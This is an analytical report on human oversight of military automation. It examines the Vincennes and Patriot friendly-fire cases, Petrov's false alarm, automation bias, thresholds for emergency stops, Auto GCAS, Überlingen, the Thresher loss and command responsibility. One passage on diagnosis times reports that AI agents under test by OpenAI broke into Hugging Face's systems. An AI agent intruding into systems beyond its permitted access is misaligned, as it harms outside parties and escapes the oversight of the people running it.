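The report that the airliner was an F-14 probably had a technical cause that nobody on board recognised. The identification supervisor had selected the Airbus on his console, but the console would keep receiving transponder replies from the area around the airfield until someone changed the setting by hand. Investigators think it picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, whose signal carried unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions. Aegis never recorded a military code for the airliner. An adviser who knew how the console worked could have asked the supervisor which area it was set to.

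Catching the altitude error required no engineering knowledge. A petty officer who coordinated tactical information kept announcing, eventually in shouts, that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them." Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

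The large screens at the front of the room did not display altitude in real time, so Captain Will Rogers could not see it there for himself. He had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer supervising the operators. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, concluded that the move removed a double check on the operators' reports. He still considered it a sound tactical decision whose effect Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen.

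A correct warning did reach Rogers three minutes before he fired. But "possible COMAIR" gave him no evidence and suggested no action. A more useful warning might have been:

> Aegis shows this track climbing and has no military code for it. The F-14 report comes from one reading on a separate console. It may be an airliner. Have someone read you its altitude from the console before you fire.

Saying this takes about 15 seconds, in which the Airbus would have flown about a mile and a half.

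The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether better information would have changed the outcome. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that altitude alone would have settled the matter, because an unidentified aircraft from an airfield that the military also used was still flying straight at the ship and ignoring its warnings. Rogers's conduct gives Fogarty and Crist some support. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he let it pass that point because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he would expect from a fighter. So he was willing to wait for better evidence, although he had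 only about a minute and a half left to get it.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and had just come under Rogers's tactical control, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. Two of his crew later recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing them. A witness described people in the operations room yelling that it was a commercial aircraft. The public timeline, from which officials removed some entries, includes no message from the Sides telling the Vincennes any of this.

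Nearly ten hours after the emergency, a written report from the Vincennes repeated the mistake, describing the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet. The airliner actually passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. Crowe's first public account also described it as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

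The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon had announced changes to the ships' displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Crowe also wanted the air-warfare officers to confirm any important report that changed their understanding of the situation just before the captain fired. This would have been the easiest remedy, since the adviser on the Vincennes only had to look down at his console.

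### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Vincennes crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the ship's system had it right. In the Iraq war fifteen years later, the error was in the U.S. Army's Patriot system, which misclassified friendly aircraft. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that its software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Both airmen died. Eleven days later Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

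*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, says testers had known for years from a series of operational tests that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach crew training or operating procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

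Other warnings came closer to the war. A CBS-11 television crew (2004) spent the weeks before the invasion with a Patriot battalion in northern Kuwait. The crew reported problems with the batteries and, later, hundreds of false missile tracks. Its technical claims deserve some caution, because it also says both lost aircraft appeared on radar as ballistic missiles, while the British inquiry and Hawley say the Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

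The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. Together with Hawley's review, it shows that the relevant knowledge was spread among people who were not in contact with each other.

| Who | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's testers | The software sometimes misclassified aircraft. | Whether crews could catch its mistakes |
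| The Patriot crew | A track was coming straight at them. It matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile and did not answer their transponder query. | That it was a friendly aircraft descending towards its base |
| The Tornado's crew | They had checked their transponder switches. | That the transponder had a fault, which the cockpit warning may not have shown |
| The airspace planners | The speed and height procedures for aircraft returning to the base | How those procedures would bring aircraft into the likely arcs of Patriot missiles, which the planners had not taken into account |

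The Patriot crew could not easily ask anyone else. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted transponder check that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry thought the poor connection might have made those codes harder to get.

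The British inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley says it had less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably better for this case, since the inquiry examined the loss directly and had statements from American witnesses. A minute might have been long enough for the crew to ask the neighbouring battery whether it knew of any friendly aircraft nearby, but in ten seconds the crew could have done little more than accept or reject what was on the screen.

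The British inquiry found that US Army instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crews learned to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

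Instant trust made some sense for the war the Army had prepared for, in which many missiles would arrive together. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. defense secretary, pointed out that the war in Iraq was very different. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two aircraft losses amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, which an engineer might consider a low error rate, but they were also two of only 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent. A crew about to fire needs the second figure, because it shows how often the target is friendly when the system recommends a shot and the crew agrees. Nobody could have calculated that figure before the war, but an adviser could have warned crews that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber missiles.

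In the F/A-18 case, two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, whose staff then had to respond quickly, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. A second report like this may add less confirmation than it seems to, because if both batteries run the same software and track the same aircraft, they can make the same mistake. Investigators also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, though the public summary did not say how. In the Tornado case, by contrast, Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

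Both services changed their procedures afterwards. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers make the cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. The U.S. Army (2004) said it had modified Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. The Defense Science Board advised giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

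The Army also tested a new fire coordination centre at battalion level, which Hawley compares to the operations room of an Aegis cruiser. It was meant to stop leaving firing decisions to two people alone in a van. Crews trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. In the trials that followed, which used the new arrangement and revised software, they still faced lost network connections and badly matched radar tracks, and simulated friendly-fire incidents remained far too common. Hawley's team had warned before the trials that crews were completing training events without reaching the required standard. The official request to release the software mostly left out these human problems.

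Hawley's team reread twenty years of reports on how people worked with Patriot and found that many of the problems had begun to appear in earlier tests. Hawley acknowledges that specialists in his own field had not raised the alarm, and that others had dismissed the problems as training matters to fix later. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes certifying military AI before the government awards a contract, so that the armed forces and Congress share evidence about where a system is likely to fail. Certification would make weaknesses harder to ignore, but the Patriot crews would still have needed someone to turn the evidence into training and orders.

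### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Serpukhov-15, near Moscow, was the control centre for the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer there reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and within minutes it reported four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

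Petrov described his reasoning in interviews, including with *The Washington Post* in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was an engineer who knew the satellite system well, and he did not fully trust it because it was new. Operators of other sensors told him they had seen nothing. Even so, he thought there was about a 50% chance that the alarm was real.

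Petrov understood the warning system and was also the officer on duty, so he didn't have to explain a technical doubt to someone else before it could affect the report. But he had no authority to decide whether to launch missiles. He advised his superiors, and they had to decide what to do. His case therefore fits the view that technical staff should only advise, as long as the adviser is already at the console and the commander is willing to listen.

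He also had much more time than the crews in Kuwait or on the Vincennes. An American missile would have needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, which left him several minutes to question the alarm, while the Patriot crew had a minute at most.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for the other two because it rests largely on Petrov's memory. Russian diplomats at the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started a nuclear war, since a launch required confirmation from several sources. His report was therefore less decisive than popular accounts suggest, though this doesn't affect whether his judgment was sound. His reasoning is also easier to admire because the alarm was false, since an enemy that wanted to destroy the Soviet leadership before a larger attack might have begun with five missiles.

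### Too much trust in machines or in people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Hawley applies the term to the Patriot crews of 2003. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how the bias varies with people's knowledge of AI. Their experiment involved 9,000 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

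People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of officers, a short introduction to AI could make a commander worse at questioning it. A course would need to include cases in which the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The British inquiry implied this when it criticised the Patriot crews' lack of practice with false alarms.

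This result has two limitations. Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign participants' AI knowledge, so another trait of the more knowledgeable participants, such as their education, may explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public sitting safely at a screen. Fear of an incoming missile might make a crew more willing to accept the machine's warning, since wrongly rejecting it could kill them.

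An organisation can strengthen or weaken this bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The Army tended to trust the machine, while the Navy kept people at the centre of decisions. The paper concludes that the risk depends on training, doctrine and institutional culture as well as on the technology. The caution Montgomery found among Aegis operators fits this account.

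The comparison is useful but does not prove that the Navy's approach is safer. The two services face different threats, and a ship's captain has a larger staff than a Patriot battery does. People also made the decisions when the Vincennes used Aegis, and they acted on a mistaken account of events despite accurate data. Such accidents still happen. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that an American cruiser shot down a jet from its own carrier group during a deployment in which the group fought the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen.

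Crews can trust colleagues too readily for much the same reason they trust a machine. The adviser on the Vincennes believed his operators because they had been reliable before, just as a Patriot crew believed software that had successfully engaged missiles. In both cases, a check that did not depend on the source of the error could have helped. The adviser could have looked at the altitude reading on his own console. The Patriot crew had not received the simpler transponder code, which would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left that mode working.

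In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision. On the Vincennes, even a simple program of this kind could have alerted the captain that his crew was reporting the aircraft as descending while the radar showed it climbing.

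### How long a diagnosis takes

An adviser may detect a problem in seconds but need days or months to explain it. Navy analysts received the Vincennes's data tapes on 6 July 1988, three days after the shooting, and sent their first results on 8 July, even though the tapes were of excellent quality and the analysts had to explain only a few minutes of recorded activity. The British inquiry into the Tornado published its summary after 14 months, and even then identified a power failure only as the most likely reason the transponder was silent. The report on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear, partly because the head of Central Command asked for a review of its findings, according to a news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

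Current AI systems can be hard to diagnose even for the companies that build them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

This is only a rough guide to how long a military adviser would need. OpenAI had to find out who was responsible for an intrusion, whereas a captain usually knows which of his guns is firing. But OpenAI also had advantages a unit in the field would lack. It had built the agents and was running the test, and no enemy was jamming its communications. If its specialists needed a week to connect the damage to their own system, an engineer on a frigate probably could not explain a new fault in a similar system before the next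 missile arrives.

A crew can often act without the full explanation, as the frigate's crew did with the friendly drones. The crew of the Vincennes could read the Airbus's altitude without understanding the identification console.

An adviser who waits until she is sure what caused a contradiction will usually speak too late. It is better to report it first and investigate afterwards. To limit false alarms, the commander's critical information requirements could list the contradictions that matter, such as radar showing that an aircraft reported as diving is climbing.

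Some faults produce no conflicting data in time to reveal them. If a target recogniser mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher and no other sensor covers the vehicle, the display will appear normal. The adviser may learn of the mistake only from the wreckage, so her best chance to prevent it is to tell the commander before launch which kinds of vehicle the recogniser was not trained on.

### What better advice could have changed

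The loss of the Tornado is the strongest case for better technical advice, though the advice would have had to come before the war. Patriot's programmers had written broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, based on many types used worldwide. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A technical adviser could have explained to commanders why the broad criteria were dangerous in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The adviser could also have recommended withholding permission to fire in self-defence from any battery that had not received the simpler transponder codes, although that would have left its crew more exposed to a real anti-radiation missile.

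Once the Tornado appeared on the screen, advice was much less likely to help. The crew did not know that it lacked important information, and the people who might have supplied it were at the other end of a radio relay. An adviser inside the van would have seen the same display and lacked the same codes. She might have urged the crew to wait for the flight path to change, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed everyone there.

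Advice during the emergency had a better chance on the Vincennes. The correct altitude was available in the room, and the captain had shown that he would hold fire when the evidence was incomplete. An adviser could have taken only a few seconds to correct the reports that the airliner was diving. This might not have saved the airliner, because most of the captain's other reasons for suspicion would have remained. A separate technical adviser might not have done better than the officer who already had the job, unless she had been free to watch the data while everyone else followed the gunboats. Giving her authority to hold the missiles would have risked delaying the response to a real attack. A mistaken Iraqi attack had hit another American ship, the frigate USS Stark, the year before, and American commanders had since received clearer instructions that they did not have to wait for an enemy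 to fire first.

Petrov's superiors received the advice they needed from someone who could explain why he doubted the computer. A better-informed adviser could not have removed Petrov's uncertainty, because the only conclusive test was to wait and see whether any missiles arrived.

These cases do not show how often technical warnings succeed. They are well known because they ended in disaster or narrowly avoided it, so they are not a representative sample. Inquiries seldom record when an operator points out a faulty track and the captain tells the crew to ignore that track, or when a mistaken warning delays a shot and nothing bad happens. To estimate the success rate, armed forces would have to log warnings, including mistaken ones, during ordinary operations and exercises.

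## Whether emergency stops make matters safer

Even when a warning reaches the commander in time, the choice can be hard. Shutting down a gun that is working properly may let a missile through. Recalling a surveillance drone leaves the soldiers below without their lookout, and the drone may crash on the way home or come down where the enemy can collect it. But leaving a faulty weapon running endangers other people, such as the pilots of friendly aircraft.

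### The stopping threshold

A short calculation shows how sure someone should be that a system is misbehaving before stopping it. Let p be the chance that the system is misbehaving, H the harm if a misbehaving system continues, and D the harm of stopping a sound one.

| | System is sound | System is misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
| **Let it continue** | No harm | H |
| **Stop it** | D | No harm |

Over many similar cases, letting the system continue does an average harm of pH, and stopping it does an average harm of (1 − p)D. Stopping is better when pH > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

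p > D / (D + H)

In an invented example, a gun that mistakes friendly drones for hostile ones might do 100 units of harm on a quiet day if left running, while shutting down a working gun might do 25. The threshold is 25/125, or 20%, so the crew should stop the gun if the chance that it is faulty is higher than that. During a missile raid, shutting down a working gun might do 300 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 300/400, or 75%. An engineer who puts the chance of a fault at 40% should therefore want the gun stopped before the raid but left running during it.

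Nobody can measure lives in units, but the calculation depends only on the ratio of D to H. A commander who accepts a threshold of 0.20 would tolerate up to four needless shutdowns to stop one faulty gun. Most officers could discuss that trade-off without algebra. The calculation covers accidents, not attacks the commander knows are unlawful.

The table also counts no harm from stopping a faulty system, though in a raid there often is some. A gun that misidentifies drones may still hit missiles. If shutting down the faulty gun did 50 units of harm, the threshold would rise from 0.75 to about 0.86. If the faulty gun prevented more harm than it caused, the crew should leave it on however sure they were of the fault. If the crew could instead make the gun hold fire on drones alone, with 20 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 0.17 even during the raid.

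A single alarm may not raise the chance of a fault to even a low threshold. Suppose the gun has an identification fault in one hour out of every 100, and its alarm goes off in 90% of the faulty hours and 5% of the fault-free ones. In 10,000 hours, the crew would hear the alarm in 90 faulty hours and 495 fault-free ones, so the chance of a fault when it went off would be only about 15%. If a second alarm, equally accurate and with independent errors, went off in the same hour, the chance would rise to about 77%.

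### Who should set it, and the cost of asking

An engineer can estimate p better than most people on the ship, but D and H depend on whether missiles are coming, who is nearby and what the gun is protecting. The commander should therefore set the threshold before the operation, with advice from the engineer and the lawyer. He will need at least two thresholds, one for quiet periods and one for raids, and a named officer to announce when the ship moves from one to the other. He should also tie each threshold to something the crew can observe, since nobody at a console can tell a 20% chance from a 25% one. In a quiet period, for example, one mismatch with the drones' flight plan might be enough to stop the gun.

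Asking for permission during an incident can also do harm, because a misbehaving gun can cause damage while the engineer waits for an answer. Let L be that harm, p the probability that the gun is misbehaving, and D the harm done by stopping a gun that is working properly. If the commander always answers correctly, the average harm is pL from asking and (1 − p)D from stopping the gun at once. The engineer should therefore stop it without asking when p > D / (D + L).

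On the quiet day, with D at 25 and L at 40, that threshold is about 0.38. She should ask the commander if she thinks a fault is 30% likely, but stop the gun and then report if she thinks it is 50% likely. If all the harm would happen before the answer came, L would equal H and the threshold would drop back to 0.20. It would also be 0.20 if the commander knew no more than she does, because waiting would gain nothing. In the raid, with the same L, she would need to be about 88% sure of a fault to stop the gun before asking.

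There is less reason to ask first when the commander can quickly reverse a stop. If a one-minute pause on the quiet day did only five units of harm, she should pause the gun whenever the chance of a fault is above 11% and let the captain decide during that minute. This is the best argument for giving technical staff limited authority to stop the gun, but it depends on the gun restarting reliably.

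### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter aircraft has one of the best records of emergency automation. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When only an immediate, hard pull-up will avoid the ground, the software takes the controls, levels the wings and climbs. It needs no action from the pilot, so it works even if the pilot is unconscious. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out from g-forces over Nevada about six months apart. Both men survived, and in one case the software took over at about 2,600 feet.

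Sources differ slightly on how many pilots and aircraft the system has saved. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the highest count, 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including an F-22 whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The numbers are small, but an unconscious pilot in a dive has almost no other way to survive, so the system probably deserves most of the credit. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is a developer's estimate. The U.S. Navy is convinced enough to begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

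Avoiding the ground ranks last among the system's three design priorities. According to the FAA VAIL project, the software does nothing unless it can establish both that the danger is real and that a pull-up would help. The U.S. Air Force's Air Combat Command likewise wants the system to activate only when required. Designers are cautious because false alarms had led pilots to ignore older warning systems or switch them off, and because a needless pull-up can disorient a pilot.

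The software can wait because a pull-up works as well at the last possible moment as it would ten seconds earlier. In the terms used above, L is zero until that moment, and by then p is close to one. A gun firing at friendly drones does harm from the first shot, so its operator has to act on weaker evidence.

Needless activations can be common when designers have not tuned a system to its surroundings. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that a version for light aircraft protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. When researchers checked it against records of more than 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have taken control needlessly on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. If one flight in 10,000 were in real danger, such a system would take control needlessly on about 3,000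 flights for every aircraft it saved. For airliners, the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described a concept limited to less than one unwanted activation per million flights.

Pilots wanted the final say over their aircraft, so the early test team let them override the automatic ground collision avoidance system at any time. Extensive testing and talks with F-22 pilots changed the team's mind, according to *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. One likely reason is that a manoeuvre that starts at the last moment leaves no room for a pilot to pull the other way. The F-16 version still has an override, Defence Blog reports. Pilots quickly came to trust the system once they saw results. Mark Skoog, a member of the test community, described a "complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction,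 according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft through their transponders and, when a collision is less than a minute away, directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minutes.

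The controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot with no official duty on the flight pointed out the command to climb, but the instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know what TCAS had commanded, repeated his order. The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending, but another radio call drowned out part of their report, and the controller did not notice it.

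The BFU concluded that the controller's order would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. In a passage quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, it also found that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Two warship crews could make a similar mistake if each halted its gun, believing the other ship would cover the gap.

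The Tupolev's crew had contradictory guidance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) told governments in a letter (ICAO 2002) that its 1997 training guidance already advised pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict. But ICAO's operating procedures let pilots use their best judgement, and the Tupolev's flight manual gave the controller priority. According to FlightGlobal, both crews were following their own countries' procedures.

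Two airliners had nearly collided over Japan in January 2001 in similar circumstances, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). The Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) reports that ICAO clarified in November 2003 that pilots must follow TCAS at once, even if a controller orders the opposite. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft's movements, whereas a controller may not know that TCAS has issued a command. Once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the manoeuvre is over.

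Some pilots still followed the controller. The aviation journalist David Learmount describes a later incident in which a Boeing 767 climbed on a controller's order, contrary to its TCAS instruction, and came within 120 metres vertically of an Airbus. In 2015 EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close. Crews had failed to follow TCAS in two of the seven most severe cases. Armed forces that decide whose order prevails will probably also need to practise following that rule.

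Technicians had contributed to the danger at Überlingen by switching things off. They were working on the control centre's equipment that night and had put the radar into a mode without its visual collision warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know the warning was missing. He at first refused to let them switch off the main telephones, but agreed when someone asked again a few minutes later. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose equipment showed the conflict, then tried to ring him and could not get through.

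Managers had assigned a technical expert to support the controller during this work, but nobody had told the controller, who took the expert for another technician. The expert was not a controller and could not judge how overloaded the controller had become. An adviser should therefore find out what the operators would lose before anyone shuts down part of a weapon system, and the operators need to know who the adviser is.

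### The shutdown aboard USS Thresher

An automatic shutdown may have helped to sink the American submarine USS Thresher, which was lost with everyone aboard during a deep-dive test on 10 April 1963. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that seawater had probably entered through an opening two to five inches across, and that an electrical fault had then shut down the reactor. But USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* describes an analysis of underwater sound recordings which concluded that the electrical failure came first, stopping the reactor's cooling pumps and so causing the shutdown. A U.S. Naval Institute article also casts doubt on major flooding, since the escort ship's crew heard the hull collapse but no water rushing in.

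On either account, the shutdown left the crew with few ways to rise. Stopping a reactor that has lost its cooling pumps protects the core, but the procedure at the time also cut off steam to the engines. On the Thresher, the main steam valves closed automatically, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017). The submarine also had a weak system for blowing water out of its ballast tanks, and ice blocked the same equipment in a later test on a sister ship.

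Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, testified that the heat left in a reactor after a shutdown could drive a submarine to the surface. His organisation had developed a procedure for this before the Thresher sank, and at least one shallower-diving submarine had reportedly used it, but the Navy approved it for all its nuclear submarines only afterwards. Nobody knows whether a few more minutes of propulsion would have saved the crew. Running the cooling pumps at slow speed, which a battery could sustain, might have avoided the shutdown, but the submarine force received that advice only after the court of inquiry recommended it, the U.S. Naval Institute reports.

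*Did flawed operational rules doom the Thresher?* (2020), an opinion article in The Day, asks whether Rickover was too focused on avoiding a reactor accident. The records released so far do not explain why he withheld the procedure. The question still matters because engineers who write shutdown rules alone may count damage to the machine in H but leave the loss of the ship out of D. Battle-short switches guard against that danger.

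### When the link fails

A commander must decide in advance what an uncrewed vehicle will do if it loses contact with its operators. Designers usually offer some version of four responses.

| Response | When it works well | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Return** | The route home is clear and navigation still works. | The drone leads the enemy to its base, or a friendly gun shoots it down on the way. |
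| **Loiter** | The interruption is short. | It runs out of fuel, or the enemy shoots it down as it circles. |
| **Land** | There is empty, friendly ground below. | It hits someone, or the enemy captures it. |
| **Continue** | An unarmed drone is surveying empty sea. | It carries out a mission that the commander has since cancelled. |

An enemy who knows how drones are set to respond to lost contact can exploit the setting. A single jammer can send a whole patrol home if every drone is set to return, or stop operators from calling off a mistaken attack if every drone is set to continue. If the jamming also blocks satellite navigation, a drone set to return may be unable to find its base.

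The delay before the response begins matters too. If a drone turned back after every two-second interruption, it would achieve little in hilly country. If it waited 30 seconds at 50 metres a second, it would fly another 1.5 kilometres without supervision, which could take it as far as a village.

Commanders can combine circling, returning and landing to suit each stage of a flight. A drone 20 kilometres from base needs 400 seconds to get home at 50 metres per second. With power for 600 seconds, it could circle for up to 200 seconds in case the link came back, then return, and land at a chosen empty site if its power ran low. The commander would change the plan once the drone crossed into enemy territory, where landing means capture. The adviser can explain which sensors would still work under jamming and how much the estimate of remaining power might be wrong.

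For an armed vehicle, the commander should set the emergency-stop rules for movement and weapons separately. Holding fire and flying home is often the safest setting for an attack drone, but disarming other vehicles can leave people undefended. If jamming disarmed all six boats screening a convoy, the merchant ships would lose much of their protection just as an attack was beginning. The captain might therefore need crewed ships nearby before relying on a rule that would be sensible for a patrol drone.

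### Why this evidence does not justify automatic fire

The record of Auto GCAS supports automatic intervention when software can measure the danger and testers have counted the needless activations. The Überlingen collision shows the need for a settled order of priority, and the loss of the Thresher shows the need to leave the crew another way to protect themselves. A rule that pauses a gun when it tracks a drone on the friendly flight plan could meet all these conditions, but a general power to shut down the ship's defences because something looks odd would not.

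Needless defensive fire can kill people, whereas a needless pull-up by Auto GCAS usually only startles the pilot and spoils a manoeuvre.

Identifying the danger is also harder. Mountains stay where the map shows them, and TCAS works with aircraft whose transponders answer its signals, but an enemy missile sends no reply. Neither did the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can therefore look like a threat to a gun that is working properly. An engineer who found no fault in the gun would have established that p, the chance that the machine is misbehaving, was low, but would still not know how likely the approaching object was to be hostile.

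Auto GCAS can also do nothing when the evidence is poor, because a conscious pilot may still recover the aircraft. If a ship's gun holds fire on a real missile, the crew may have no other defence left. That can justify firing on uncertain evidence, but it does not make the evidence more reliable. A force also should not order crews to obey a weapon's recommendation to fire just because pilots must obey TCAS. A mistaken TCAS command usually leads to a short climb or descent, whereas two airmen died because the Patriot crew trusted their system.

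A commander would need evidence from tests of a gun before letting it fire by itself. Testers could remove the gun's ammunition, fly friendly drones and aircraft towards it, some with broken transponders and some under jamming, and count how often it would have fired. They would also have to send imitation missiles at it, because a gun that never fired would pass the first test.

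## Who answers when advice or an emergency action goes wrong

A gun that passes every such test may still shoot down an airliner. The victims' families will want compensation, the armed force will want to know whether anyone broke its rules, and a prosecutor may look for a crime. Each may find a different person or body responsible, or nobody. Criminal lawyers usually start with the commander.

### Command responsibility, element by element

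The main treaty rules on command responsibility are Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Article 87 requires states to make their commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches of the law of war. Article 86 covers superiors who fail to do so, and Article 28 sets out when the Court can convict them.

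| Element | Protocol I | Rome Statute, Article 28 | Difficulty when a machine errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relationship** | A superior and a subordinate. Article 87 adds other people under the commander's control. | The commander has effective control over the forces. | A weapon is neither a subordinate nor a member of the forces. |
| **Underlying wrong** | The subordinate breached the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol. | The forces committed a crime that the Court can try. | Perhaps nobody committed a crime. |
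| **Knowledge** | The superior knew, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion. | The commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known. | A warning about a software fault is not a warning about anyone's crime. |
| **Failure** | The superior did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress the breach. | The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. | A commander can stop a gun but cannot punish it. |
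| **Causal link** | The text states none. | The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. | Without a crime, there is nothing for the failure to have caused. |

The difference between the two knowledge tests could matter to a commander who discourages bad news. The Protocol requires that the information was available to him, but the Rome Statute test is stricter for the commander. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia committed crimes in the Central African Republic, the Court's pre-trial judges (2009) read "should have known" as a duty to find out. The appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly weighed what a commander so far from his troops could do. A captain whose radio link was jammed could make a similar argument.

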